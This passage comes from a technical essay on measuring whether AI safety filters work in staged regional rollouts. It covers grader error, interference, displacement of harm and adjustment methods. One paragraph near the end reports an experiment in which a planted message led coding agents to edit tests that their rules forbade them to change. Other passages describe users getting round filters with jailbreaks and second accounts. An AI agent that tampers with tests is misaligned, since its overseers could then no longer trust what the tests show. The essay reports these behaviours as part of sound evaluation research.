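| 3 | 5/70 = 0.071 |
| 4 | 1/70 = 0.014 |

If all six incidents happened in one region, the lottery had an even chance of assigning that region to wait, so the result is no evidence for the filter.

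All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. Drug-safety reviewers allow for under-reporting by repeating their calculations with the number of observed cases multiplied by up to 10, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. Multiplying makes no difference when no cases were observed, so the developer has to adjust the limit instead. If it detects one incident in ten, it has a 5% chance of recording none in a given quarter even when 30 are expected to occur.

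### What an imperfect grader does to the result

Detection of harmful outputs depends on the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless outputs it doesn't flag. Suppose the grader catches 80% of harmful outputs and raises 20 false alarms per 100,000 turns, and the filter halves the true rate of harmful outputs.

| Per 100,000 turns | Without the filter | With the filter | Reduction |
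|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 35 | 17.5 | 50% |
| Harmful outputs that the grader catches | 28 | 14 | 50% |
| False alarms | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| All flagged outputs | 48 | 34 | 29% |

The misses don't change the percentage reduction here, because the grader misses the same share of harmful events in both groups. The whole error in that percentage comes from the false alarms, which the filter doesn't reduce. The false alarms don't affect the absolute difference, because they add equally to both groups, but the misses shrink it from 17.5 to 14. The false alarms also reduce statistical power. Detecting the apparent 29% reduction takes about 330,000 turns per group, while a perfect grader would need 130,000.

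Twenty false alarms per 100,000 turns means a specificity of 99.98%, which is far better than many applications need. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%. A safety grader with those error rates would raise about 3,200 false alarms per 100,000 turns. A filter that halved the true rate of 35 per 100,000 would then lower the measured rate by about half a percent.

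Analysts can correct for both kinds of error with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the waiting regions, this gives (48 − 20)/0.8 = 35 per 100,000 turns. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model graders and derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's own error rates. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width is useful when a model gets 30% of answers right, but useless for an outcome that occurs in 0.035% of turns. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 20 per 100,000 with a standard error of 5 per 100,000, people would have to label about 80,000 harmless turns.

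With too few labels, the correction formula can give impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language-model judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the estimate of the judge's specificity was based on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A grader with low sensitivity can hide a filter's effect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) evaluated a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge carries no information about the true rate. If a rollout relied on this kind of judge, both groups' recorded rates would be near zero, and the developer might wrongly infer that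 the filter was unnecessary.

### When the measure changes what gets counted

A constant detection error is less of a problem than one that differs between the two groups, and a safety measure can easily cause such a difference. Suppose the filter halves harmful outputs by removing only those that the grader would also have caught. Of the 28 per 100,000 that the grader flagged before, 10.5 remain, along with all seven that it missed. The grader's sensitivity therefore falls from 80% to 60% in the regions with the filter. Even without false alarms, the measured reduction is 62.5% instead of 50%.

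Correcting both groups with the same sensitivity and specificity doesn't solve this. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem when comparing two language models. He measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Applying a shared correction favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In his simulations, once the judge's quality differed enough between the models, a shared correction was worse than none.

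Incident counts also depend on how harm is reported and logged. Suppose 100 users a month are harmed in the waiting regions and 10% report it. In the other regions the filter halves the harm, but its block notice links to a complaint form, and the share who report doubles. Both groups then send in ten reports, and the filter appears to do nothing. Logging can have a similar effect. If the developer stores full conversations only where the filter runs, its investigators can trace an injury to the chatbot there, but the same injury elsewhere is not counted.

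Measuring harmful outputs per turn overstates a filter's effect when users rephrase blocked requests. Suppose a user would get a harmful answer on the first attempt without the filter, but with it is blocked four times and gets the same answer on the fifth. The rate per turn falls by 80%, from one in one to one in five, although the user still gets the answer. A rate per user or per attempted task would show no improvement.

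Most of the remedies are cheap compared with adding regions:

- The developer draws a random sample of turns from every region in the same way, whether or not the filter is on, and applies one frozen version of the grader to what users actually saw. User reports and the filter's own log can't replace this sample.
- The grader and the human reviewers don't know which group a turn comes from. A standard block message would give it away, so the developer has to count those turns automatically and keep them out of the review. Reviewers shouldn't see the grader's verdict either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it.
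- People check the flagged turns. With a million graded turns in each group, the example gives 480 flagged turns without the filter and 340 with it. If the reviewers judge correctly, they will confirm 280 and 140, and the reduction is 50% again. This takes 820 decisions, about a hundredth of the labels needed to estimate the false-alarm rate directly.
- People also look for misses, separately in each group, because a drop in sensitivity would otherwise pass for a success of the filter.

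Harmful outputs that the grader misses are hard to find by random sampling. In the waiting regions, the grader misses seven per 100,000 turns, so 20,000 random unflagged turns would contain one or two. A second grader with a much lower threshold can pick out suspicious turns. Reviewers then check a larger share of these than of other turns, and the analyst weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for failures too rare to appear in their own data. The developer can also plant known harmful outputs among the graded turns. If the grader's sensitivity is 80%, a hundred planted outputs would estimate it with a standard error of 4 percentage points. However, they should resemble the outputs that get past the filter, and the developer may not know how to write those.

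### When harmful outputs can stand in for incidents

A rollout in a few regions will nearly always produce enough harmful outputs to count but too few incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which collects news reports, contained three individual cases of actual self-harm, suicide or murder-suicide for that year, after duplicates and general articles were removed.

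The 4 million figure is rough and may well be too high, because it extends OpenAI's data on its own users to all chatbots and applies failure rates from a test set of difficult conversations. But most such conversations would never reach a database even if they did harm. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system played a part, record it and report it, and then whoever runs the database has to find the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, 1.6% would end up in the database. A rollout that raised the share passing one step from a half to three quarters would increase recorded incidents by 50%.

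A single change in what companies publish can dominate a count of recorded harms. In a second database, the AI Incident Database, the number of matching harms rose from two in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each represented many cases, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

Raw incident counts also grow with use. Reported incidents with self-driving vehicles in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They argue that stable reporting biases cancel out in a comparison over time if the measurement procedure stays fixed. The same holds for a comparison between regions, as long as the safety measure does not change how incidents are reported.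 A developer has an advantage over outside researchers because it knows how many conversations each region had.

Whether a fall in harmful outputs implies a fall in incidents depends on how outputs lead to incidents. For sexual content involving minors, the output is itself a large part of the harm, so counting outputs comes close to measuring the harm. For dangerous instructions, the link depends on whether the user can easily get them elsewhere. For self-harm, the link is weaker still. Mengesha and colleagues note that the people in the best-known suicide cases had often confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages, and that models tend to get worse in long conversations. Suppose 1% of harmful outputs occur in such conversations and lead to all of the serious incidents. A filter that removes 60% of the other harmful outputs but none of these would reduce the total by about 59% and prevent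 no serious incidents.

The developer can narrow this gap by counting a more severe outcome that is still frequent enough to analyse. OpenAI did something similar before a release, when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated tasks for its coding agent. It reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour. In a rollout, the developer might count harmful outputs in long conversations, or to users who have mentioned a plan to hurt themselves. About 70 independent events would again be enough to detect a halving if the regions were otherwise alike.

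The results should still include incidents, with a confidence interval. If the regions with the filter have two incidents and the waiting regions have four, the estimated reduction is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 95% reduction to more than three times as many incidents, even if the incidents are independent. Investigators will usually learn more by reading the two conversations from the regions with the filter and finding out how they got past it.

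## Should users, customer groups or whole regions be randomised?

A developer with only eight regions may have hundreds of business customers and a hundred million users, so randomising customers or users would avoid most of the problems of small numbers. In the earlier example, detecting a 20% reduction takes 22 regions per group. Business customers probably differ more than regions do, so suppose that k is 0.5 and each customer has 100,000 turns, including 35 harmful outputs. The Hayes and Bennett formula then gives 92 customers per group, which a large developer may well have. Randomising individual users takes about a million turns per group, provided that harmful outputs occur independently. With this many customers or users, the minimum attainable p-value is no longer a concern.

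Randomising small units risks interference, where people in one group are exposed to the other group's treatment. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, give this as one of two common reasons why medical researchers randomise whole clusters. The other is that some treatments have to be introduced for a whole hospital or school. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, say that researchers testing algorithms can randomise individuals if the system treats individuals, but should randomise groups if they can't cleanly limit exposure to some people within a group.

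### The assumption of no interference

Let z be the complete list of which units have the filter, and zᵢ the entry for unit i. There is no interference if the outcome Yᵢ of every unit satisfies

Yᵢ(z) = Yᵢ(z′) whenever zᵢ = z′ᵢ.

No interference means that a unit's outcome depends on whether it has the filter itself, but not on which other units have it. Assigning the filter at random doesn't make this true. The exact test of the hypothesis that the filter has no effect on any unit is valid without this assumption, but the usual interpretation of the estimated effect and the intervals obtained by inverting the test both depend on it.

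Safety measures are especially likely to violate the assumption because some users try to get round them. Suppose the lottery assigns the filter to half of all accounts. A blocked user who opens a second account has an even chance of getting one without the filter. The harmful output then still occurs, but the developer counts it in the group without the filter. Employees can also get round the filter by asking a colleague whose account doesn't have it. In both cases the filter looks more effective than it is. The developer can prevent much of this by randomising larger units, such as whole companies or all accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device.

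Jailbreaks are harder to contain because they spread through public forums. How fast people find them also depends on how many accounts have the filter. If only 5% do, few people have a reason to look for a way round it, and those few can often just use another account. Once every account has the filter, thousands of people may look, and only one has to succeed and publish the prompt. A small trial can therefore measure the filter's effect during the trial correctly and still overestimate its effect after a full launch, whether the trial randomises users or regions. An attacker with an account in each group can also send the same request from both to find out what the filter blocks.

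Interference can also make a measure look less effective than it is. If the developer suspends people who publish jailbreaks, users in the comparison group lose access to new jailbreaks too. Their rate of harmful outputs falls, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

### When harm moves elsewhere

Suppose two regions each have 100 harmful events a month. The developer turns on the filter in one region, and it stops 40 events there. But the people behind 20 of those 40 connect through the other region and succeed. The developer now sees 60 events with the filter and 120 without it, which looks like a 50% reduction, but the total has fallen only 10%, from 200 to 180.

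Neither number predicts the effect of a worldwide launch. The 50% is too high because 20 of the 120 events in the comparison region happened there only because of the filter. The 10% is the correct effect of covering one region while leaving the other open, but after a worldwide launch there is no open region left. What happens then depends on what the 20 people do:

- If they give up, each region has 60 events, and the reduction is 40%.
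- If half of all blocked attempts lead to another attempt elsewhere, and the filter stops 40% of those too, each region has 125 attempts and 75 events. The reduction is 25%.
- If they succeed with another company's chatbot, the developer's own count falls by 40%, but the worldwide number of harmful events falls by only 20%.

The trial can't show which of these will happen, because during the trial people could still use an unfiltered region.

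In a staged rollout, displacement makes the filter look more effective with each wave. The table shows a hypothetical rollout across eight regions with 100 events each, in which displaced events spread evenly over the regions still waiting for the filter.

| Regions with the filter | Events in each | Events in each waiting region | Apparent reduction | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 103 | 42% | 2.5% |
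| 2 | 60 | 107 | 44% | 5% |
| 4 | 60 | 120 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 60 | 160 | 63% | 15% |
| 7 | 60 | 240 | 75% | 17.5% |

The filter works equally well in every row. A pilot in one region gives the estimate closest to the 40% that the filter stops, but its p-value can't be below 0.125 because there are only eight possible assignments. If the rate in the waiting regions rises each time a new wave starts, the developer should suspect displacement, although a new jailbreak could also cause such a rise.

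It helps to count users in the region where they were before the launch. Under the framework by Kahan and colleagues, researchers should specify in advance how they will handle people who change clusters. If the developer can recognise the 20 people who moved, it can assign their events to their home region, and the comparison becomes 80 against 100. That 20% difference is the filter's effect on the people in one region while they can still escape it. But the developer often can't recognise a person who returns with a new account.

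### Measuring interference with a two-stage lottery

To measure interference, the developer has to vary how many other users have the filter. In a two-stage design, also called a randomised saturation design, the developer randomly chooses what share of each region's users will get the filter, then randomly picks those users. The following rates per 100,000 turns are an invented example.

| Share of the region's users with the filter | Users without the filter | Users with the filter |
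|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | – |
| 50% | 48 | 24 |
| 100% | – | 28 |

Covering everybody lowers the rate from 40 to 28, or by 30%. Comparing users within the half-covered regions overstates the effect, because it suggests that the filter halves the rate. Some of the harm in those regions has moved to users without the filter, whose rate is 48, compared with 40 in regions where nobody has it.

Such designs usually assume that nothing spills over between clusters, and that within a cluster a user's outcome depends only on whether they have the filter and how many others do, not on which others have it (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*). The last part is doubtful for jailbreaks, since blocking the one user who publishes them may matter more than blocking a thousand others. If the assumption is wrong, a significant result may reflect that instead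 of the spillover the developer wanted to test. Even comparing fully covered regions with uncovered ones gives the effect of a worldwide launch only if the assumption also holds when everyone, or no one, has the filter.

The obvious test for spillover is to average the outcomes of the untreated users in each cluster and then shuffle the clusters' treatment labels. Liu and colleagues show with an extreme example that this test can reject the null hypothesis of no spillover far too often. There are 20 clusters of two users each. In each cluster, one user's outcome is always −1 when untreated and the other's is always +1, so there is no spillover. A lottery picks one cluster and one of its two users to treat. In the other 19 clusters, the two untreated users average 0. The chosen cluster has only one untreated user, so its average is −1 or +1. In half of all experiments it is +1, and a one-sided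 test for an increase then returns a p-value of 1/20, so the test's false-alarm rate is 50% instead of 5%.

The problem is that the lottery also changes which users enter the average. Liu and colleagues solve it in three steps.

1. Before the lottery, the analyst decides how many untreated users to include from each cluster. The number must be small enough for the cluster to have that many under either share.
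2. After the lottery, the analyst randomly draws that number from the untreated users of each cluster in the comparison.
3. The analyst averages the outcomes of the selected users and shuffles the labels of those clusters.

Any given set of users then has the same chance of selection whichever share its cluster received, so the shuffling is valid. In a region with a million users, the obvious test would probably be only slightly inaccurate, because the average over half a million people hardly depends on which half is chosen. The error could be serious in companies with a few dozen employees, or where a handful of heavy users produce most harmful outputs.

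Liu and colleagues also applied their method to an experiment in Malawi that varied the share of schoolgirls offered cash transfers across 41 areas. In simulations based on this experiment but without any spillover, a conventional regression had false-alarm rates of 6% to 12%, depending on the outcome, while their test's rate stayed close to 5%. None of their tests on the real data was significant, but they could have missed spillovers because only 9 to 14 areas were assigned to each share.

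A developer with eight regions can learn even less. With four regions at 0% coverage and four at 50%, there are 70 possible assignments for testing spillover, but the developer can't measure the effect of full coverage because no region has it. With a third coverage level, at least one comparison between two levels includes no more than five regions, and therefore has at most ten possible assignments.

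*Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (Viviano and Rudder, 2020) proposes a design for a few large regions that estimates only the effect of slightly increasing coverage, including spillovers. It treats slightly different shares of people in two similar regions, such as 45% and 55%, and divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in shares. Viviano and Rudder tried it with weather forecasts for more than 250,000 farmers in 25 counties of Pakistan. Extending the service made farmers' beliefs about the next day's weather more accurate when about half of them received it, but had almost no effect when 70% did. This is probably because farmers share weather information with others, as 80% said they did in a survey.

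The method assumes that the regions would respond alike and that spillovers between them are negligible. Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies the noise by ten. The developer can't infer from the effect of going from 45% to 55% what happens when the last unfiltered accounts disappear. In the example with eight regions, if the displaced users give up once the last region is added, more than half of the total reduction comes from adding that region.

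### Customers of very different sizes

Randomising business customers is often a good compromise because colleagues mostly share work within their own company. But customers can differ greatly in size. Suppose one of ten customers has 91% of all conversations and the other nine have 1% each, and all ten have the same rate of harmful outputs before filtering. If a filter removes 10% of harmful outputs at the large customer and 50% at each of the others, the average reduction is 46% across customers but 14% across conversations.

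Both averages are correct, but they measure different effects. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, call them the cluster-average and participant-average effects. They consider the average over participants most relevant for a hospital programme to reduce deaths, because it gives the effect on the whole population. The average over clusters can also be useful when the aim is to change how clusters behave, for example how doctors prescribe antibiotics. For a safety filter, the average over conversations shows how much harm the filter prevents, and the average over customers shows what a typical customer can expect. For differences and risk ratios, the two averages are the same unless the effect varies with cluster size.

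The choice of analysis determines which average the developer gets. A simple mean of the customers' rates gives the average over customers, and weighting the rates by conversations gives the average over conversations. The simple mean of regional rates recommended earlier describes the average region. Mixed-effects models, such as the Hussey and Hughes model, weight the data for precision. According to Kahan and colleagues, these models can give biased estimates of both averages when the effect depends on the size of the customer or region.

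Averaging over clusters can give a different result from averaging over participants. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, reanalysed a trial of blood transfusion rules in six hospitals, which had between 91 and 201 patients each. The two averages differed by more than 10% for 5 of the 17 outcomes, although with six hospitals some of this may be chance. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* reports another trial in which the estimated odds ratio was 1.38 (p = 0.17) when averaged over clusters and 1.65 (p = 0.04) when averaged over participants. An analyst who chose between them after seeing the results could decide whether to report a significant effect. Researchers following the 2026 framework therefore state the weights as part of the research question.

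When one customer dominates, randomising whole customers can't give a precise average over conversations, because whichever group includes that customer consists almost entirely of its conversations. The ten customers provide roughly as much information as 1/Σwᵢ² = 1.2 customers of equal size, where wᵢ is each customer's share of conversations. If the large customer's contract allows it, the developer can randomise users within that customer and whole companies among the rest, and report the two results separately.

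### Testing the chosen level of clustering

Even without interference, outcomes within a company or region can rise and fall together. A permutation test that shuffles users is still valid if a lottery assigned them individually. But if there was no lottery, or the analysis relies on a regression model, the analyst has to decide which units to treat as independent. Cai (2022), in *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering*, cites simulations in which treating related observations as independent raised the false-alarm rate to as much as ten times the intended level. Choosing larger clusters than necessary leaves fewer of them and can reduce power.

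Cai's test checks whether small clusters, such as business customers, are independent within larger ones, such as regions, when there are only a few of each. The analyst gives each customer a plus or a minus, depending on whether its unexplained variation pushes the estimated effect up or down. If customers are independent, each region should have a mixture of pluses and minuses. The analyst measures how one-sided the regions are and compares this with every other possible pattern of signs. Suppose there are three regions with four customers each, and all the customers in a region have the same sign. Only 8 of the 4,096 possible patterns are this one-sided, so the p-value would be 0.002 if the true effect were known. Because the effect has to be estimated, Cai uses the largest p-value across all possible values of the estimation error, which makes the test conservative.

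The test requires many users per customer and independent regions. It can't detect negative correlation and doesn't test for interference. Two customers' rates can be unrelated in normal times and still affect each other once one customer gets the filter and its users look for a way around it.

### Randomising within an agent's run

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as looking up an order and then cancelling it. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomises a safety check at each step. Each time the agent proposes an action, the system records everything that has happened so far and tosses a coin to decide whether a stronger model reviews the proposal. The stronger model can replace the action. If there is no review, the action goes ahead.

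A review at one step can change all later steps, so its effect depends on whether later proposals are reviewed too. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of a single review in two cases, one where later reviews are still assigned at random and one where there are none. They also estimate the gain from reviewing every action of a certain kind throughout a run. The estimate with random later reviews needs only the known probabilities of review, while the others also rely on a statistical model of how the effect depends on earlier steps. The researchers checked this model by running nine review policies 456 times each on simulated customer-service tasks. For eight of the nine, the directly measured gain was within the model's 95% interval.

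The method can show which actions are worth reviewing. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing one action that involved times or calculations, with later reviews still random, raised the task score by an estimated 1.8 points on average (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one of the tools used in these actions, which builds timestamps, the estimate was 6.9 points per review (1.2 to 12.6). The team examined 49 groups of actions in this environment without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the timestamp result is a candidate for a second experiment.

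The team randomised an attack instead of a safeguard. In coding tasks, some with contradictory tests, they randomised whether the agent received a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The message raised the probability of a violation by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points when one attempt was left. The intervals for these estimates overlap, so it is not certain that agents are more vulnerable near the end.

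These experiments used relatively small models and simulated tasks. The analysis also assumes no interference between runs. With real users, that assumption fails if someone restarts a blocked task until it goes through, or if agents share a memory.

### Choosing the unit

User-level randomisation is clearly better when a measure works within one person's conversations and people have little reason to avoid it, as with a fix for fabricated facts or a better response to signs of suicidal thinking. The developer should then assign users rather than single conversations, so that the same person doesn't keep switching between versions. For a filter against deliberate misuse, linked accounts or whole companies are safer units. If the developer can randomise at two levels, it can assign individual users to get a precise estimate and use a few regions where everyone gets the measure to look for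 displacement.

Sometimes the developer cannot choose which unit to randomise. If a law requires a safeguard for every minor in a country from a certain date, the developer cannot randomise those minors from then on. A contract may promise a business customer that the model will behave the same way for all its employees, so the company is the smallest unit that can be randomised. If the filter runs on servers that handle a whole region's traffic, the developer may have to randomise regions. If people use the chatbot without logging in, the developer may be unable to give the same person the same version every time.

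A developer may still be able to randomise users when lawyers have to clear a filter's launch country by country. Once a country is cleared, the developer can run a separate user-level experiment there by withholding the filter from a random tenth of users for a month, provided there is real doubt about whether it works.

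## How can more be learned from the same few regions?

A developer that has to randomise whole regions usually can't get more of them, but it can remove some of the noise. Much of that noise comes from pre-launch differences between regions, which the developer can see in its logs.

### Adjusting for each region's earlier rate

Let r be the correlation, across regions, between the rate before the launch and the rate the same regions would have afterwards without the measure. As in Roth and Sant'Anna's method, the analyst subtracts β times the earlier rate from the later one. If regions vary equally in both periods, the share of the between-region variance that remains is

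1 + β² − 2βr.

The share of variance that remains is smallest at β = r, where it equals 1 − r². With r = 0.9, that is 19%. Difference-in-differences uses β = 1, which leaves 2(1 − r). That is almost as good when r is high, but it increases the variance when r is below 0.5.

| Correlation r | Variance left with β = 1 | Variance left with β = r | Regions per group to detect a 20% reduction | Smallest reduction that four against four detects |
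|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 100% | 22 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 17 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% | 12 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 5 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10% | 3 | 23% |

The last two columns assume k = 0.25, unlimited traffic and β = r. The fourth uses the Hayes and Bennett formula, and the fifth uses the power of the exact test. At r = 0.9, adjustment helps about as much as quadrupling the number of regions.

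In this invented example, the developer uses β = 0.9 and runs the permutation test on the adjusted rates.

| | Before | After | After − 0.9 × before |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 20 | 14 | −4.0 |
| | 28 | 21 | −4.2 |
| | 34 | 25 | −5.6 |
| | 44 | 35 | −4.6 |
| Without the filter | 22 | 23 | 3.2 |
| | 26 | 27 | 3.6 |
| | 36 | 34 | 1.6 |
| | 42 | 42 | 4.2 |

The raw rates in regions with and without the filter overlap. Eight of the 70 assignments give a reduction at least as large as the observed 7.75, so the two-sided p-value is 16/70, or 0.23. After adjustment, every region with the filter has a lower rate than every region without it, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The estimated reduction is still 7.75, because the two groups happened to have the same average before the launch.

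If the developer sets β in advance from older logs, a poor choice only reduces precision. For example, if the true r is 0.6, β = 0.9 leaves 73% of the variance instead of 64%. Eight regions and one pair of months give only a rough estimate of r. If the correlation in those data is 0.9, a 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.98. Comparing many pairs of past months gives a better estimate.

A jailbreak that spreads in one language lowers r, as does sampling noise, but a change that affects all regions equally, such as a model update, does not. Traffic matters more after adjustment because sampling noise is larger relative to the remaining variance between regions. At 35 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns and k = 0.25, the between-region variance is 77, and adjustment with r = 0.9 cuts it to 15. Sampling adds 35 in a region with 100,000 turns, but only 3.5 in a region with a million.

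### Pairs and restricted lotteries

The developer can also use the earlier rates to form matched pairs of regions for the lottery. With one matching variable, it can sort the regions by that variable and pair adjacent ones. In *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs*, Bai, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) analyse this design for large numbers of clusters. They prove that also matching on cluster size never makes the estimated average effect over individuals less precise, and often makes it more precise.

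Pairing has drawbacks when there are few regions. Four pairs have only 16 possible assignments, so the two-sided p-value from a randomisation test can't fall below 0.125. Pairing also raises the cut-off for a t-test from 2.45 with eight unpaired regions to 3.18 with four pairs, because the test has only four differences to work with. It therefore has to remove about 41% of the variance before the confidence interval narrows. Adjustment can remove the same variance while keeping all 70 possible assignments of eight unpaired regions, so pairing is mainly worth considering with six or more pairs.

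A covariate-constrained lottery is more flexible. The developer lists all the possible assignments, discards those in which the groups differ too much on chosen characteristics, and draws one of the rest. The HEALing Communities Study used this method to assign 67 communities in four US states to start a programme against opioid overdose deaths either at once or after two years. Within each state, the two groups had to differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations in average population and in average overdose death rate. Rural communities also had to be divided evenly between the groups, as did urban ones, or nearly so where the number was odd. In Massachusetts, 644 of the 12,870 ways to split 16 communities in half met these conditions.

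In *Performance of model-based vs. permutation tests* (2022), Tang, Heeren and colleagues simulated this trial 5,000 times per scenario. They compared a permutation test with a t-test and a z-test, both based on a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. The t-test used standard errors corrected for small samples, and the z-test used the model's ordinary standard errors.

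| Test | False alarms, 67 communities | False alarms, 16 communities | Power for a 20% reduction, 16 communities | Power for a 40% reduction, 16 communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected t-test | 5.0% | 4.1% | 40% | 88% |
| Uncorrected z-test | 7.2% | 11.1% | 60% | 96% |
| Permutation test | 5.6% | 5.0% | 35% | 85% |

The z-test seems the most powerful only because it rejects the null hypothesis too easily. The corrected t-test detected slightly more real effects than the permutation test and kept its false-alarm rate at the intended level.

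Tang and colleagues also tried a stricter balance limit of 0.05 standard deviations. No assignment in Kentucky met it. In Massachusetts, 44 did, and the permutation test's false-alarm rate rose to 8.7%. They attribute this rise to the small number of acceptable assignments and note that earlier studies found permutation tests reliable with more than 100.

This result is consistent with the test being exact, because the simulation kept one assignment fixed and varied only the deaths, while the test's guarantee is an average over the whole lottery. If an assignment has little in common with the others on a short list, its result will be the most extreme more often than its share, and the others' results less often. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a higher false positive rate for a trial that has already drawn the unusual assignment.

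The stricter limits hardly improved power, probably because the analysis already adjusted for death rates and rural status. When the team removed adjustment variables from the Massachusetts analysis, power fell and false alarms rose in nearly all scenarios.

A developer with eight regions has only 70 possible assignments, already fewer than 100. It can exclude at most 30 of them and still be able to reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05. That allows one useful restriction, because exactly 30 assignments put the two regions with the highest rates in the same wave. Excluding those leaves 40 assignments and a minimum p-value of 2/40. I would add no further restrictions and would adjust for the smaller differences in the analysis.

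### Turning the measure on and off

In a switchback design, the developer divides time into blocks and randomly decides for each block whether the measure is on. Each region can then be compared with itself several times, with the measure on and off. If the measure is on in four of eight weeks, a single region has 70 possible assignments, the same number as eight regions split once into two groups of four.

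Switching the filter on and off within each region can make the estimate of its effect much more precise. Suppose a developer has eight regions and eight weeks, and each region's weekly rate varies independently around its own level, apart from changes that all regions share. If the developer records a four-week baseline and then turns the filter on in four of the regions for the remaining four weeks, the standard error is 0.5 times the weekly noise. In a switchback with the filter on in four regions every week, and for four weeks in each region, the standard error is 0.25 times the weekly noise. The developer would need 32 regions to get the same precision without switching.

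Carry-over from one week to the next can bias this comparison. Suppose the rate of harmful outputs is 40 per 100,000 without the filter and 20 with it, and half of the people it blocks come back and succeed in the next week without it. The rate in those weeks is then 50, and the filter seems to prevent 30 harmful outputs per 100,000 instead of 20. A measure that suspends accounts makes the difference too small, because the suspended users are still gone when the measure is off. The permutation test of no effect at all remains valid in both cases.

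Longer blocks reduce carry-over, as does ignoring the first days of each block, but both leave less usable data. Twelve weekly blocks, with the measure on in half of them, allow 924 possible assignments in a region, while four three-week blocks allow only six. Choosing a block length therefore requires some knowledge of how quickly users react. A filter that users meet once and forget may need blocks of only a day, but a new jailbreak can circulate for months.

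For many safety measures, the developer shouldn't use a switchback. If there is good reason to think a self-harm safeguard works, switching it off every other week exposes people to harm to get a smaller standard error. The developer also can't switch off an age check that the law requires. Attackers may notice the pattern and wait for an unprotected week.

Switchbacks are much easier to justify when both states are acceptable. A developer could alternate between two thresholds for the same filter, or between two wordings of a refusal, to learn which blocks fewer harmless requests.

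### Building a comparison region

A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated regions that resembles a treated region before the launch. The weights are zero or positive and add up to one. The analyst chooses them to minimise the squared differences between the average and the treated region in the periods before the launch.

| Region | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
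| A (filter from month 4) | 40 | 44 | 38 | 31 |
| B | 30 | 36 | 30 | 32 |
| C | 50 | 52 | 46 | 48 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 70 | 74 |

Here, an equal mix of B and C matches A's rate exactly in the first three months. In month 4 that mix has a rate of 40, so the estimated effect is 31 − 40 = −9. Region D gets no weight because its rate has been climbing all along. Difference-in-differences with equal weights includes D and gives about −14.

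An exact match over three months isn't strong evidence, because it may reflect random noise rather than real similarity. The method also can't match the region with the highest rate, since no weighted average of the others can be that high. Many months of stable logs make both problems easier to see and let the developer test the weights on months it didn't use to choose them.

Kennedy-Shaffer and colleagues adapted synthetic controls to staggered rollouts. For each treated region in each period, the analyst compares the region's outcome with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of the regions still waiting, and then averages the differences. To get a p-value, the analyst repeats the whole calculation, including the choice of weights, under other start orders. Kennedy-Shaffer and colleagues prove that a simple version of the method is unbiased if regional outcomes are distributed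 symmetrically around a common average. Rates of harmful outputs wouldn't meet this condition if a few regions had extremely high rates.

Another simulation used seven clusters that started one at a time. When all clusters had the same time trend, regression models of the Hussey and Hughes type had the most power. When clusters followed one of two different trends, synthetic controls had more power than the plain vertical comparison but less than methods that also compared each cluster with itself over time. All the permutation tests had false-alarm rates close to 5%. The same regression models with standard large-sample p-values gave false alarms too often when trends differed, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 90% of the time.

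### Can a model return a smaller p-value?

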